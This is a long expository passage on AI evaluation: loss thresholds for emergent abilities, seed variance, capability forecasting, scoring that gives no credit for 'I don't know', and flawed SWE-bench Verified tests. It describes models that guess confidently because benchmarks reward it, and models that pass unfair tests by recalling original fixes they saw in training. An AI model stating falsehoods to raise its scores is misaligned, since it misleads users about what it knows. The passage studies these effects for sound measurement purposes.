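In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) disputed that a finer metric makes the curves smooth. They trained three models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text, and tested each one about every 43 billion tokens. They also did 28 training runs with smaller models or less text, using the same text mixture and basic design. They plotted the scores on 12 tests against training loss instead of model size.

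On eight of the tests, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, all three large models scored at the level of random guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then their scores began to rise. Those four tests were MMLU, C-Eval (a Chinese exam test), GSM8K (school math problems) and a Chinese translation of GSM8K.

Plotting scores against loss puts models of different sizes on one curve. A small model trained on a lot of text can reach the same loss as a larger one trained on less, and in these experiments such models had about the same scores. When the researchers plotted the scores against training compute, the models fell on different curves. An ability that seems to need a large model may therefore need only a low enough loss, which a smaller model can reach by training on more text. Du and colleagues therefore define an emergent ability as one that is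 absent in models with higher loss and present in models with lower loss.

Changing the axis also stretches the curve, but it cannot remove a corner, where the slope changes suddenly. Suppose the loss has a floor of 1.7 and each tenfold increase in compute cuts the part above the floor by a fifth. Starting from 2.50, the loss falls to 2.34, 2.21, 2.11 and 2.03. Each tenfold increase lowers the loss by less than the one before, so a score that rises in a straight line as loss falls will flatten out against the logarithm of compute. The score will still first rise above the level of guessing at the same model on either axis.

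Du and colleagues next replaced accuracy on MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous scores, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score. Both showed the same threshold as accuracy. The Brier score improved before the threshold, but they argue that this early improvement was not learning. Their Brier score sums the squared errors over all four options, so lower is better. A model that always gives option A a probability of 100% scores 1.5 on average, while one that always gives each option 25% scores 0.75. The second score is better, though neither model has learned anything about the questions. Only scores below 0.75 show knowledge, and the models did not reach them until their loss fell to about 2.2.

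The same argument weakens the evidence from LaMDA, whose jumps disappeared under the Brier score. Du and colleagues assume that Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo divided the score by the number of options, which makes the score for guessing 0.25 with two options, 0.1875 with four and 0.16 with five. On that assumption, only the largest LaMDA model beat guessing on the four tasks, so most of the smooth improvement came from models spreading their guesses better across the options. The argument does not affect the GPT-3 arithmetic results, which did not use the Brier score.

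A flat stretch at the guessing level could hide a slight early improvement, because chance alone can move a score of 25% by about 0.7 points either way on MMLU's 14,042 questions and by about 2.3 points on the 1,346 questions from C-Eval. The evidence for the later rise comes from only three training runs, since none of the 28 additional runs got clearly above guessing on the four tests. The figure of 2.2 applies only to this mixture of text and this way of dividing it into tokens. Even so, these results show that switching to a continuous score does not always make the threshold disappear.

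### Runs that differ only in their random seed

A random seed fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the network's starting values and the order of the training data. Developers usually train one model of each size, so a progress curve normally shows one seed per size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 200 small models at each size on addition, changing only the seed. The training data used numbers of up to 35 digits, and the test used 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the runs split into a high-accuracy group and a low-accuracy group, with few in between.

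An invented example shows how such a split affects a curve. Suppose a successful run scores 90% and a failed one 5%, and that the share of successful runs at four increasing sizes is 5%, 25%, 55% and 85%. The average score climbs steadily, from about 9% to 26%, 52% and 77%, although each run scores either 5% or 90%. A laboratory that trained one model of each size would most likely see scores of 5%, 5%, 90% and 90%, and might report that the ability emerged at the third size.

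The experiment produced much the same pattern. The most common score jumped at a certain size, while the average and the share of runs above 20% accuracy mostly rose gradually. On a separate counting task, the researchers could get either a sudden jump or a nearly straight line by choosing which seed to plot.

Exact-match scoring did not cause the split. When Zhao and colleagues rescored each answer by its highest token loss, which is a continuous measure, the two groups remained.

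To test a real language model without 80 full training runs, researchers made 80 copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters. They reset the last attention layer and the output layer of each copy with a different seed, then trained the copies further on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 10% of the mixture, one group of copies scored close to 0% because they did not answer in the multiple-choice format. The others scored 25%, the level of guessing, or better. Copies of a model three times as large all scored around 25% or better. The loss on MMLU answers also split into groups, but the loss on the training text did not, so a developer who watched only the training loss could not have told the groups apart.

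Failures of format may explain part of the threshold that Du and colleagues found on MMLU. Zhao and colleagues attribute sudden rises on that test to models learning how to give a valid answer, so the threshold might mark that step while knowledge of the subjects grows gradually. Format cannot explain all of it, because GSM8K has no options to choose from and showed a threshold at the same loss, while RACE, a reading test with a format similar to MMLU's, improved from the start.

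The work on seeds contradicts one side's view that a continuous score always turns a jump into a gradual rise. It also contradicts the other side's view that an ability appears at one fixed size, since some runs succeeded at sizes where most failed. Models still had to reach a minimum size. On addition, highly successful runs first appeared abruptly at three layers, well below the size at which most runs succeeded. Someone who trained many small models could estimate how the chance of success rises with size, which may be easier to forecast than the result of one run. The evidence comes from very small models and a partly reset one, so it does not establish how much the largest models vary between seeds.

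### Jumps inside a single training run

Comparing finished models cannot show how any of them acquired an ability, so Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) followed individual training runs in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*. They used Pythia, a family of small open models with checkpoints, or copies saved throughout training, and studied five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds at each size.

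In one task, the model had to complete the second copy of a repeated string. Every run of the two largest sizes learned to do this, but some runs of smaller models never did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, though the timing varied with the seed. The researchers plotted the probabilities from one run, in which the correct token's probability stayed very low for a long time and then rose sharply from one checkpoint to the next. A pass mark or a long answer can't explain this jump, because the score is the probability of a single token.

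The researchers traced the change to attention heads, the parts of the network that determine which earlier tokens it draws on at each step. Before the jump, the relevant heads spread their attention almost evenly. Afterwards, some attended to the previous token and others to the token that the model needed to copy. To test whether this mattered, the researchers imposed the attention patterns of 16 heads from the checkpoint after the jump on the checkpoint before it. The earlier model then achieved most of the later one's performance. The researchers had chosen those heads because they had the largest effects, so the test shows that the patterns were enough to produce the ability, but it does not rule out other changes.

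They also built an artificial task for which they knew the correct attention pattern. A one-layer model had to compute 16 outputs, each of which depended on three of 16 inputs. Its loss stayed level for long periods and dropped sharply whenever it learned another output. When the researchers biased its attention towards the relevant inputs, it learned the whole task smoothly and almost at once.

These experiments are strong evidence that some changes inside a model are abrupt, at least for small skills such as copying. The checkpoints were 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000, so "abrupt" here means within less than 1% of training. If a model learns thousands of such skills at different times, its overall loss can still fall smoothly. How sudden an ability like writing a working program would look to a user depends partly on whether it requires one such change or a great many.

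### Why multiple-choice accuracy is hard to forecast

If researchers could forecast an ability before it appeared, it would matter less to a safety team whether the change inside the model was abrupt. Training loss is easy to forecast, but accuracy on multiple-choice tests has proved much harder. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) looked for the point at which predictability is lost, using five model families and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. The team included Miranda and Koyejo, who had joined Schaeffer in arguing for the metric explanation in 2023.

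A tester usually gets from a model's probabilities to its accuracy in three steps:

1. Take the probability that the model gives to the correct option, out of everything it could write next.
2. Divide it by the total probability of all the listed options.
3. Score 1 if the correct option has the largest share and 0 otherwise.

The wrong options enter at the division. An invented question with four options shows the effect on three successive models.

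| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct option | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Loss on the correct option | 3.91 | 1.61 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the strongest wrong option | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Total for the other two options | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Correct option's share of the four | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Score | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The loss on the correct option improves at every step, but the score falls and then recovers. Model B is ten times as likely as model A to write the correct answer, but it has become even more likely to write one particular wrong answer. To forecast the score, a researcher would also have to forecast the probability of the most likely wrong answer.

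The researchers measured how strongly each score correlated with training compute on each question. On ARC Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, the log probability of the correct option had a correlation above 0.75 on about 90% of the questions. After the correct option's probability was divided by the total for all the options, only about 40% of the questions met that standard, and even fewer did for accuracy. The Brier score was not more predictable, because it also depends on the wrong options. A continuous metric can therefore make a curve look smoother without making it easier to forecast.

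Averaging over many questions does not remove the problem. Moving probability from one wrong option to another changes the score only if one of them is close to overtaking the correct option, so these shifts do not cancel out. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest forecasting every option on every question separately. Such a forecast has some basis, because the probabilities of correct and wrong options tend to rise together with compute. But for a given probability of the correct option, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude, and Schaeffer and colleagues left open whether the method would work.

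### PassUntil and very low pass rates

Tasks with free-form answers don't have this problem, since a model that cannot do the task scores close to zero, but it is difficult to measure how close. PassUntil, a method proposed by Hu and colleagues, keeps the all-or-nothing score and increases its resolution. A tester randomly samples answers to a question until r of them pass, where r is usually 1 or 2, then divides r by the total number of samples to estimate the pass rate. If the first correct answer comes on the 20,000th attempt, the estimate is 0.005%, whereas an ordinary test with one attempt would almost certainly record a zero. The researchers stopped at about 100,000 samples per question.

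The estimate is too high on average when r is small, because a lucky early success raises it a lot. For a true pass rate of 0.1%, the average estimate is about 0.7% if r is 1 and 0.2% if r is 2. This bias distorts a forecast less than it distorts the estimated pass rates themselves, since the small models and the large one share it.

The forecast uses the power-law formula behind the *Mirage* paper's explanation. For a model of size N, it gives:

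pass rate = exp(−c × N^(−α))

Here c and α are positive constants. If the formula is right, a graph of log(−log(pass rate)) against log(N) is a straight line, and researchers can extend the line to predict a larger model's pass rate.

Hu and colleagues trained two series of models on different mixtures of text, with sizes from 0.03 to 2.4 billion parameters. They fitted the formula to the models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and forecast the results of the largest. They made one forecast by fitting a single curve to the whole test, and another by fitting a curve to each question. For questions that small models almost never passed, the second method also used the loss on the correct answers. HumanEval is a programming test, and the other two tests come from BIG-bench.

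| Test (model series) | Measured pass rate | Error with one curve per test | Error with one curve per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (1) | 5.99% | +9.3% | −0.05% |
| HumanEval (2) | 4.28% | +21.3% | +2.9% |
| Date Understanding (2) | 0.35% | +9.0% | +1.7% |
| Emoji Movie (2) | 0.26% | −8.7% | +19.3% |

The errors are percentages of the measured rate. Hu and colleagues' headline figure of 0.05% is the best of the four, and the worst is almost 400 times as large. But even a 21% error on a pass rate of 4% is less than one percentage point. These results are the most direct answer to Wei, because Hu and colleagues forecast success on the whole task. However, the forecasts extend only a short way, since the largest model was only 1.6 times the size of the next one, while GPT-3's arithmetic score jumped across a 13-fold increase in size.

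PassUntil also produced smooth curves that did not follow the formula. On five of eight BIG-bench tasks that require picking up an unusual pattern from a few examples, the pass rate rose faster and faster compared with the straight line. Hu and colleagues call this "accelerated emergence". They fitted curves to these results afterward and did not claim to have predicted them. On the other three tasks, the smallest models sometimes produced no correct answer even in 100,000 attempts.

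The usual explanation for late jumps, that a task has several steps which must all succeed, cannot account for the acceleration. Hu and colleagues prove that if each step follows the formula, then as models grow, the whole task will improve more slowly than the formula predicts, because the easy steps improve first and the hardest step then limits performance on the whole task. They suggest that a model may contain several mechanisms for the same task, and that a better one takes over in larger models. A curve fitted to the weaker mechanism would not predict the stronger one's performance. A combination of two mechanisms fits the data better than one, but they describe their check of this idea as superficial.

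PassUntil does not work on multiple-choice tests, because a model that guesses among four options passes 25% of the time. It also needs a fast, reliable way to check up to 100,000 answers per question.

### Forecasts from an expert's solution

It takes less compute to give the model a good solution and measure how well it predicts each step. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) does this with solutions written by people or stronger AI models. A model that cannot yet solve a problem may still give a high probability to a crucial step, given the steps before it. For each token in the solution, the researchers record measures such as its rank among the model's predictions. They then average these measures, sometimes giving more weight to rare tokens or to points where the model is uncertain. Ten measures and eight weightings produce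 80 proxy metrics from one pass through each solution.

They tested the proxies on 18 reasoning models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters and six difficult benchmarks in mathematics, science, programming and professional knowledge. They chose a combination of proxies using four benchmarks, used it to rank the models on the other two, and repeated this for every possible split. The average correlation with the true rankings was 0.81, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Ranking the models by their loss on ordinary web text gave a correlation of only 0.36. The best single proxy, chosen in the same way, gave 0.54, so most of the improvement over loss came from combining several measures.

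Forecasting a future model is harder than ranking existing ones. To do it, Patel and colleagues extrapolated the proxies from early checkpoints of a training run and converted them into accuracy. Their forecasts spanned an 18-fold increase in compute, much further than PassUntil's, and had roughly half the error of existing alternatives. However, those alternatives often fail. Patel and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Lourie and colleagues in which only a minority of the published laws for forecasting benchmark scores extrapolated reliably.

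Converting a proxy into accuracy also requires results from models that already do better than chance. Developers could take a rising proxy as a warning that their models are getting closer to an ability no model has yet shown, but they would still have to guess what proxy score corresponds to success.

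## Factual question tests that give no credit for "I don't know"

Most benchmarks of factual questions score "I don't know" as 0, the same as a wrong answer. A developer who trains a model to admit it doesn't know instead of guessing may therefore see its score stay flat or even fall, because some of the guesses would have been right.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), three of the four from OpenAI, argue that this scoring helps explain why models still "hallucinate", or state plausible falsehoods with confidence. They trace the problem to two stages of development. In the first, the model learns to predict text, but it can't infer arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, from patterns in that text. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. In the second stage, developers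 could train the model to decline such questions, but they usually compare versions by accuracy, which favours versions that guess.

### Why guessing pays

Suppose a model has a probability p of answering a question correctly. With all-or-nothing scoring, its expected score is p if it answers and 0 if it abstains, so answering is better whenever p is above 0. OpenAI's article *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of guessing an unknown birthday, which has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. On 10,000 such questions, a model that always guessed would get about 27 right and 9,973 wrong, but would still rank above a model that always abstained.

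The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty L for each wrong answer:

expected score for answering = p − (1 − p) × L

Abstaining still earns 0, so answering pays only if p / (1 − p) is greater than L. Suppose testers want models to answer only when their confidence exceeds some threshold t. If they set L = t / (1 − t), the condition becomes p / (1 − p) > t / (1 − t), which is true exactly when p > t. A threshold of 0.5 requires a penalty of 1, and a threshold of 0.75 requires a penalty of 3. (The 2025 paper gives the second penalty as 2, which is a misprint.)

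| Probability of being right | Expected score, no penalty | Penalty of 1 (t = 0.5) | Penalty of 3 (t = 0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 | −0.80 | −2.60 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | −1.00 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

A model that is 60% sure should answer under the middle rule and abstain under the strictest one. Testers can create the same incentives without negative marks by giving 1 for a right answer, t for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer. The two versions rank models in the same order because each is a linear rescaling of the other.

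### Two OpenAI models on SimpleQA

SimpleQA is OpenAI's set of 4,326 short factual questions. Its grading separates correct answers, incorrect answers and unattempted questions, so anyone can apply a penalty for wrong answers to the published results. OpenAI compared o4-mini with a newer small model, gpt-5-thinking-mini. The last two columns apply the penalties to OpenAI's figures.

| Model | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Abstained (%) | Score with penalty of 1 | Score with penalty of 3 |
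|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 | −51 | −201 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22 | 26 | 52 | −4 | −56 |

The newer model is 2 percentage points less accurate than o4-mini, but it scores 47 points higher if each wrong answer carries a penalty of 1. Its share of right answers is 2 points lower and its share of wrong answers is 49 points lower, so it ranks higher whenever the penalty exceeds about 0.04. A user would prefer o4-mini on this test only if they considered wrong answers almost harmless.

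Larger models show the same effect on a smaller scale. Wizwand's *Fact-seeking Question Answering on SimpleQA no web* collects results, and its figures for the two small models match OpenAI's. It lists o3 at 54% right and 46% wrong, and gpt-5-thinking at 55% right and 40% wrong. Accuracy rose by 1 point, but the score with a 1-point penalty for each wrong answer rose from 8 to 15. Between GPT-4o and gpt-5-main, accuracy rose from 44% to 46%, while wrong answers fell from 52% to 47%. An accuracy curve would be nearly flat across each pair and would hide most of the improvement.

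### Knowing more or answering less

A model can also improve its penalised score just by answering fewer questions. Suppose o4-mini had declined questions at random and answered only 48%, the same share as the newer model. It would have got about 12% of all questions right and 36% wrong, for a score of −25 with a penalty of 1. Declining at random could therefore produce 26 of the 47 points of improvement. The other 21 must come from knowing more or from choosing better when to abstain.

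One way to separate these is to make both models guess. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) reran SimpleQA, first with the plain questions and then with an added instruction to make a best guess. They report the results in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version of the research published in *Nature*. Their results for the plain questions differ somewhat from OpenAI's earlier ones.

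| Model and instruction | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Abstained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, plain question | 20.6 | 76.8 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5-mini, plain question | 16.0 | 20.8 | 63.2 |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2 | 79.3 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8 | 76.7 | 1.5 |

When both models were told to guess, the newer one was slightly more accurate, so its lower accuracy without that instruction came from abstaining, not from knowing less. It had also abstained mostly on questions it would have got wrong. It was correct on 43% of the questions it first chose to answer. The instruction made it attempt another 62% of the test but raised its accuracy by only 5.8 points, so if its other answers stayed much the same, it got only about 9% of the extra questions right. Most of its improvement over o4-mini therefore came from judging better when to answer, with at most a small gain in knowledge.

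The instruction to guess also affected some larger models. It raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 37% to 46%, while Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4 gained at most one point. Ordinary accuracy scores therefore understated how much Claude could recall relative to the other three.

The same researchers tested whether scoring by accuracy would discourage a developer from adopting a method that reduces hallucination. They had each of the four models answer every question twice and then judge whether its two answers agreed. The model's first answer counted if the two agreed, and otherwise the model abstained.

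| Model | Accuracy without check (%) | Accuracy with check (%) | Penalty of 1, without check | Penalty of 1, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 61 | 43 | 52 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 42 | 5 | 28 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 36 | 2 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 34 | 7 | 14 |

The check withheld some of the models' answers without adding to their knowledge. It lowered accuracy for all four models and raised all four scores that penalise wrong answers. A team that used accuracy to choose between a model with the check and one without it would reject the check every time. This supports the argument about incentives, but the experiment set up that choice, so it doesn't show how often real developers make it. OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini even though its SimpleQA accuracy was lower than o4-mini's, so the incentive evidently doesn't decide every release.

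### AA-Omniscience

SimpleQA records abstentions but leaves the penalty to the reader. *AA-Omniscience*, a test of 6,000 questions on 42 subjects from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, builds one into its main score. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, define the index as follows:

index = 100 × (right answers − wrong answers) / all questions

Partly right answers and abstentions count as 0, so this is the rule with a penalty of 1. The prompt states that admitting ignorance is better than answering wrongly, but it doesn't give the penalty for an error. The benchmark also reports a hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among all the questions that the model did not get right.

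When the test appeared in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above 0. The table shows four of the 36 models. The last column and some other figures are approximate because they were calculated from the published ones.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Hallucination rate (%) | Wrong answers (% of all questions) | Index | Score with penalty of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36 | 49 | 31 | 4.8 | 20 |
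| Grok 4 | 39 | 64 | 39 | 0 | 19 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16 | 26 | 22 | −6 | 5 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39 | 81 | 49 | −10 | 14 |

GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy of any model, yet it scored lower on the index than Claude 4.5 Haiku, which answered less than half as many questions correctly. Larger models were generally more accurate but did not consistently hallucinate less. A curve of accuracy against model size would therefore rise more reliably than a curve of the index.

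The only later result in this comparison comes from a secondary source, the technology website Live in the Future, which reported in 2026 that GPT-5.5 had reached 57% accuracy, then a record, with a hallucination rate of nearly 90%. Even at that rate, GPT-5.5 would have given fewer wrong answers than GPT-5, because the rate applies only to the 43% of questions it failed to get right. Its wrong answers made up at most about 39% of the test, compared with 49% for GPT-5, so its index would be at least 18, up from GPT-5's −10.

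If the questions and settings were comparable, OpenAI's models improved by 18 points in accuracy and about 28 points on the index, while their hallucination rate got worse. Live in the Future concluded that the most accurate models are the ones most likely to guess when they don't know the answer. But extra guessing cannot explain OpenAI's gain, because the number of wrong answers fell, and more guessing would have raised it.

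Penalties can also apply to questions with several correct options. In *SPM-Bench*, a test on microscope images, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2026) give less credit for choosing a wrong option than for leaving out a right one. If A and B are correct, choosing only A earns 0.40, and choosing A, B and C earns 0.24. They report that Claude Opus 4.7 came first under this rule and Qwen3.5-Plus came first under exact match. But their formula gives at most 0.6 for an imperfect answer, so a model with full marks on 79.3% of questions could average no more than 0.917. They report 0.936 for Claude, so the change in ranking is not reliable.

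### Choosing the penalty

The right penalty depends on how people use the answers. Kalai and colleagues contrast an invented meaning for an acronym, which may do little harm, with a wrong figure for how many people a lift can carry. For Gemini 3 Pro, the consistency check reduced right answers by about 10 points and wrong answers by 19, so it is worth using only if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about half the credit for a right one.

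The size of the penalty for wrong answers can also change rankings. With a penalty of 0.5 instead of 1, GPT-5 would overtake Claude 4.5 Haiku on AA-Omniscience. Jackson and colleagues suggest 0.5 as a possible revision because a penalty of 1 is so harsh that a model that refused every question would have come fourth of the 36. Even the model that abstained most still attempted 42% of the questions. A single index should therefore be reported with the shares of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, so that readers can apply a penalty that suits their own use.

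Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question itself, as some human exams do. When the penalty is not stated, a model that answers rarely will score best under some penalties and a model that answers often will score best under others. When it is stated, one model can do well under all of them by adjusting how often it answers. The researchers acknowledge that people seldom attach a confidence threshold to a real question. A model could therefore follow the rule perfectly in a test and still misjudge what a user would want.

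The rule also depends on models being able to judge how likely their answers are to be right. For example, a well-calibrated model gets about 75% of answers right when it is 75% confident. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-4 was well calibrated after learning to predict text, but less so after later reinforcement learning, which rewards preferred responses. A poorly calibrated model will misjudge which questions to answer, even if it tries to follow the rule.

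In the 2026 experiment, the four larger models abstained more as the threshold rose. But without the consistency check, they all scored below 0 at penalties of 3 and 9, meaning that fewer than 75% of their attempted answers were right at the first penalty and fewer than 90% at the second. They would have scored higher by declining every question. The check improved their scores at these penalties too, so the models could detect some of their own errors but did not use that ability unless the testers made them compare answers.

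### What the leaderboards count

In June 2025, Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten benchmarks used by four prominent leaderboards and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, has another AI model score responses from 1 to 10. Its guidelines suggest 3 or 4 for a response that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 for a fair one that contains factual errors, so a made-up answer could still score higher than an honest "I don't know".

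Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions and one of the ten, ranks models by accuracy but also reports their calibration, which is how well their stated confidence matches their results. Calibration doesn't penalise false answers, so a model that answered every question wrongly with a stated confidence of 0% would have a perfect calibration score.

Some developers and testers have since begun to penalize wrong answers. Anthropic's 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 includes a "net score" that subtracts wrong answers from right ones, as AA-Omniscience does. But when Artificial Analysis released AA-Omniscience, it did not include the test in its Intelligence Index, a general ranking of models that combined ten other tests. Even when a test records abstentions, published results can leave them out. Kalai and colleagues note that SimpleQA's creators did not intend accuracy to be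 its headline figure, but that companies often report it that way, and they cite Google's announcement of Gemini 3 as an example.

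## SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and tests that reject correct code

Programmers can fix the same bug in many ways. SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs released in October 2023, checks a model's fix with tests that human programmers wrote for their own fix. Some of these tests require details that the bug report never mentions. They can reject correct code, so even a perfect programmer could score below 100%.

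### How SWE-bench marks a repair

Each task comes from one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a bug report or feature request, which programmers call an issue, and the project's code from before the fix. It then writes a patch, a set of changes to the code. Testers run two groups of hidden tests on the patched code:

- tests that failed on the old code and should pass if the patch resolves the issue;
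- regression tests, which passed on the old code and should still pass if the patch has broken nothing else.

Scoring is all-or-nothing, so a patch that fails even one test earns 0.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes a task that was almost impossible to pass. A user had reported that a function in the scikit-learn library ignored one of its settings. The hidden test required a warning with the exact wording that the project's developers had agreed on in a discussion the model could not see.

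To remove such tasks, OpenAI had 93 software developers review 1,699 tasks from SWE-bench. Three developers rated each task, and OpenAI dropped it if any of them found a serious problem, which ruled out 68.3% of the tasks. It released 500 of the remaining tasks in August 2024 as SWE-bench Verified.

### From 2% to 80.9%

The best model solved about 2% of the original SWE-bench tasks in October 2023, and the best agents solved about 20% by August 2024. With the same harness, GPT-4o solved 16% of the original set and 33.2% of SWE-bench Verified. Scores also rose among tasks of similar estimated difficulty, so easier tasks don't explain the whole increase. A curve that joins the two sets therefore contains a jump that comes from the change of benchmark, not from any change in the models.

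By early 2026 the SWE-bench Verified curve was levelling off, with the best score having risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, published on 23 February 2026, asked whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the tasks. It announced that OpenAI had stopped reporting Verified scores and advised other developers to stop too. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, checked the reports that seven laboratories publish with their flagship models and found that the last report to include a Verified score was from April 2026.

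### OpenAI's audit of 138 tasks

OpenAI examined the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any problem they reported. The reviewers found material flaws in 82 of the tasks (59.4%).

| Main flaw | Share of the 138 (%) | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tests demand a particular implementation | 35.5 | 49 |
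| Tests check behaviour that the description omits | 18.8 | 26 |
| Other flaws | 5.1 | 7 |

In one task, the model must add type information to the diagrams generated by pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The hidden tests import a function named `get_annotation`, but that name isn't in the task description, so a working patch that uses another name fails. In another task, the original programmers fixed three bugs, but the description covers only one. A model that fixes only the described bug fails the tests for the other two.

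The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI chose, which a strong model often failed. Unfair tests are one reason for such failures, so they are probably more common in these tasks than in the whole benchmark.

### Where the ceiling might be

If all 82 flawed tasks rejected every correct patch, a solver that fixed every issue without any information about the hidden tests would pass the other 418 tasks and score 83.6%.

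That ceiling would change the meaning of the slowdown. If the models passed none of the flawed tasks, a score of 74.9% left about 44 sound tasks unsolved, and a score of 80.9% left about 14. On that assumption, a rise of only 6 points meant about two-thirds fewer unsolved sound tasks.

The 83.6% ceiling is uncertain, partly because OpenAI describes the 82 tasks in two ways. In its summary, OpenAI says their tests reject correct solutions, but in the detailed results it also counts flaws in the task descriptions and calls the tasks "extremely difficult or impossible". If tests reject correct patches only in the 49 tasks that demand a particular implementation, the ceiling is 90.2%.

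In an earlier review for the research institute Epoch AI, *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) found fewer flaws. They looked at 40 of the 85 tasks that none of the top five submissions had solved, judged 14 of the 40 invalid, and estimated that 5 to 10% of the whole benchmark was flawed.

Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, gave two AI models the issue and the hidden tests for each task, and flagged the task if both models thought the tests would reject some reasonable, correct patch. On tasks that people had already checked, this method flagged 89% of those with overly strict tests and 4% of those with sound tests. On SWE-bench Verified, it flagged 117 tasks, or 23%.

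| Estimate | Flawed tasks out of 500 | Ceiling if all of them reject correct code (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Brand and Denain | 25 to 50 | 90 to 95 |
| OpenAI, tests that demand one implementation | 49 | 90.2 |
| OpenAI, all material flaws | 82 | 83.6 |
| Aggarwal and Hu | 117 | 76.6 |

Leading agents have already exceeded the lowest of these bounds, so it is not a hard limit. They could do so because a strict test rejects some correct patches but accepts those that happen to match the original. On average, the top 30 submissions solved 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others. An agent that solved 31% of the flagged tasks and all of the others would score about 84%, close to the bound from OpenAI's audit.

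### Scores above the ceiling

Ofir Press, a co-creator of SWE-bench, replied on Hacker News to OpenAI's criticism that Anthropic had reached 93.9%, and that anyone below that still had room to improve. But if OpenAI's count is right, a model with that score must have passed at least 51 of the 82 flawed tasks, even if it solved every sound one.

A model that passes a test requiring an unstated function name could have guessed the name. Many programmers would choose the same one, and the surrounding code often suggests what the tests expect. But the model could also have seen the original fix in its training data, since the projects and their histories are public. A model that remembers the name `get_annotation` can pass a test that a better programmer who hasn't seen the fix would fail. Having seen the solutions therefore helps most on tasks with unfair tests.

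OpenAI found several signs of such exposure. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a new setting called `edit_only`, which the issue did not specify. The model's reasoning included the fact that Django had added a setting of that name around version 4.1.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every task for up to 15 turns. Each could reproduce either the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini 3 Flash Preview produced the new rule for valid usernames and the line numbers of the change. GPT-5 could see the answers while it asked questions, so OpenAI used another model to check that it had not revealed them.

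These results show that the models had seen some of the tasks. They do not measure how much of any score came from memory, so OpenAI's claim that gains on Verified "increasingly reflect" exposure goes further than its evidence. Aggarwal and Hu suggest testing this by asking models with different release dates to supply the hidden details, first from the issue alone and then with access to the project's code. Details that a model can supply without the code are more likely to come from memory.

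### Loosening and tightening the tests

Submissions to the public leaderboard include the patches, so researchers can regrade old patches with different tests. Aggarwal and Hu took 2,186 patches for flagged tasks from the top 30 submissions. Each patch had failed tests for the issue but had failed no regression tests. They had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen only the test requirements that the issue did not specify, which usually meant changing about 11 lines, and 61% of the patches then passed.

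Weaker tests always let more patches through, so the researchers also loosened tests on tasks that neither model had flagged. On those tasks, 29% passed. The difference suggests that many of the original failures were unfair. If every newly passing patch counted, each submission would gain 33 to 60 tasks, or about 7 to 12 points. Aggarwal and Hu treat that as an upper bound, since a patch may be wrong in a way that the looser test no longer checks.

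Tests can also be too weak. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao et al., 2026) added tests for code that the original tests did not reach, and others designed to catch plausible but wrong patches. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng et al., 2026) reports that the new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had passed, or almost 20%. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. Wu and colleagues warn that extra tests can also reject valid alternatives, so some of the rejected patches may be correct.

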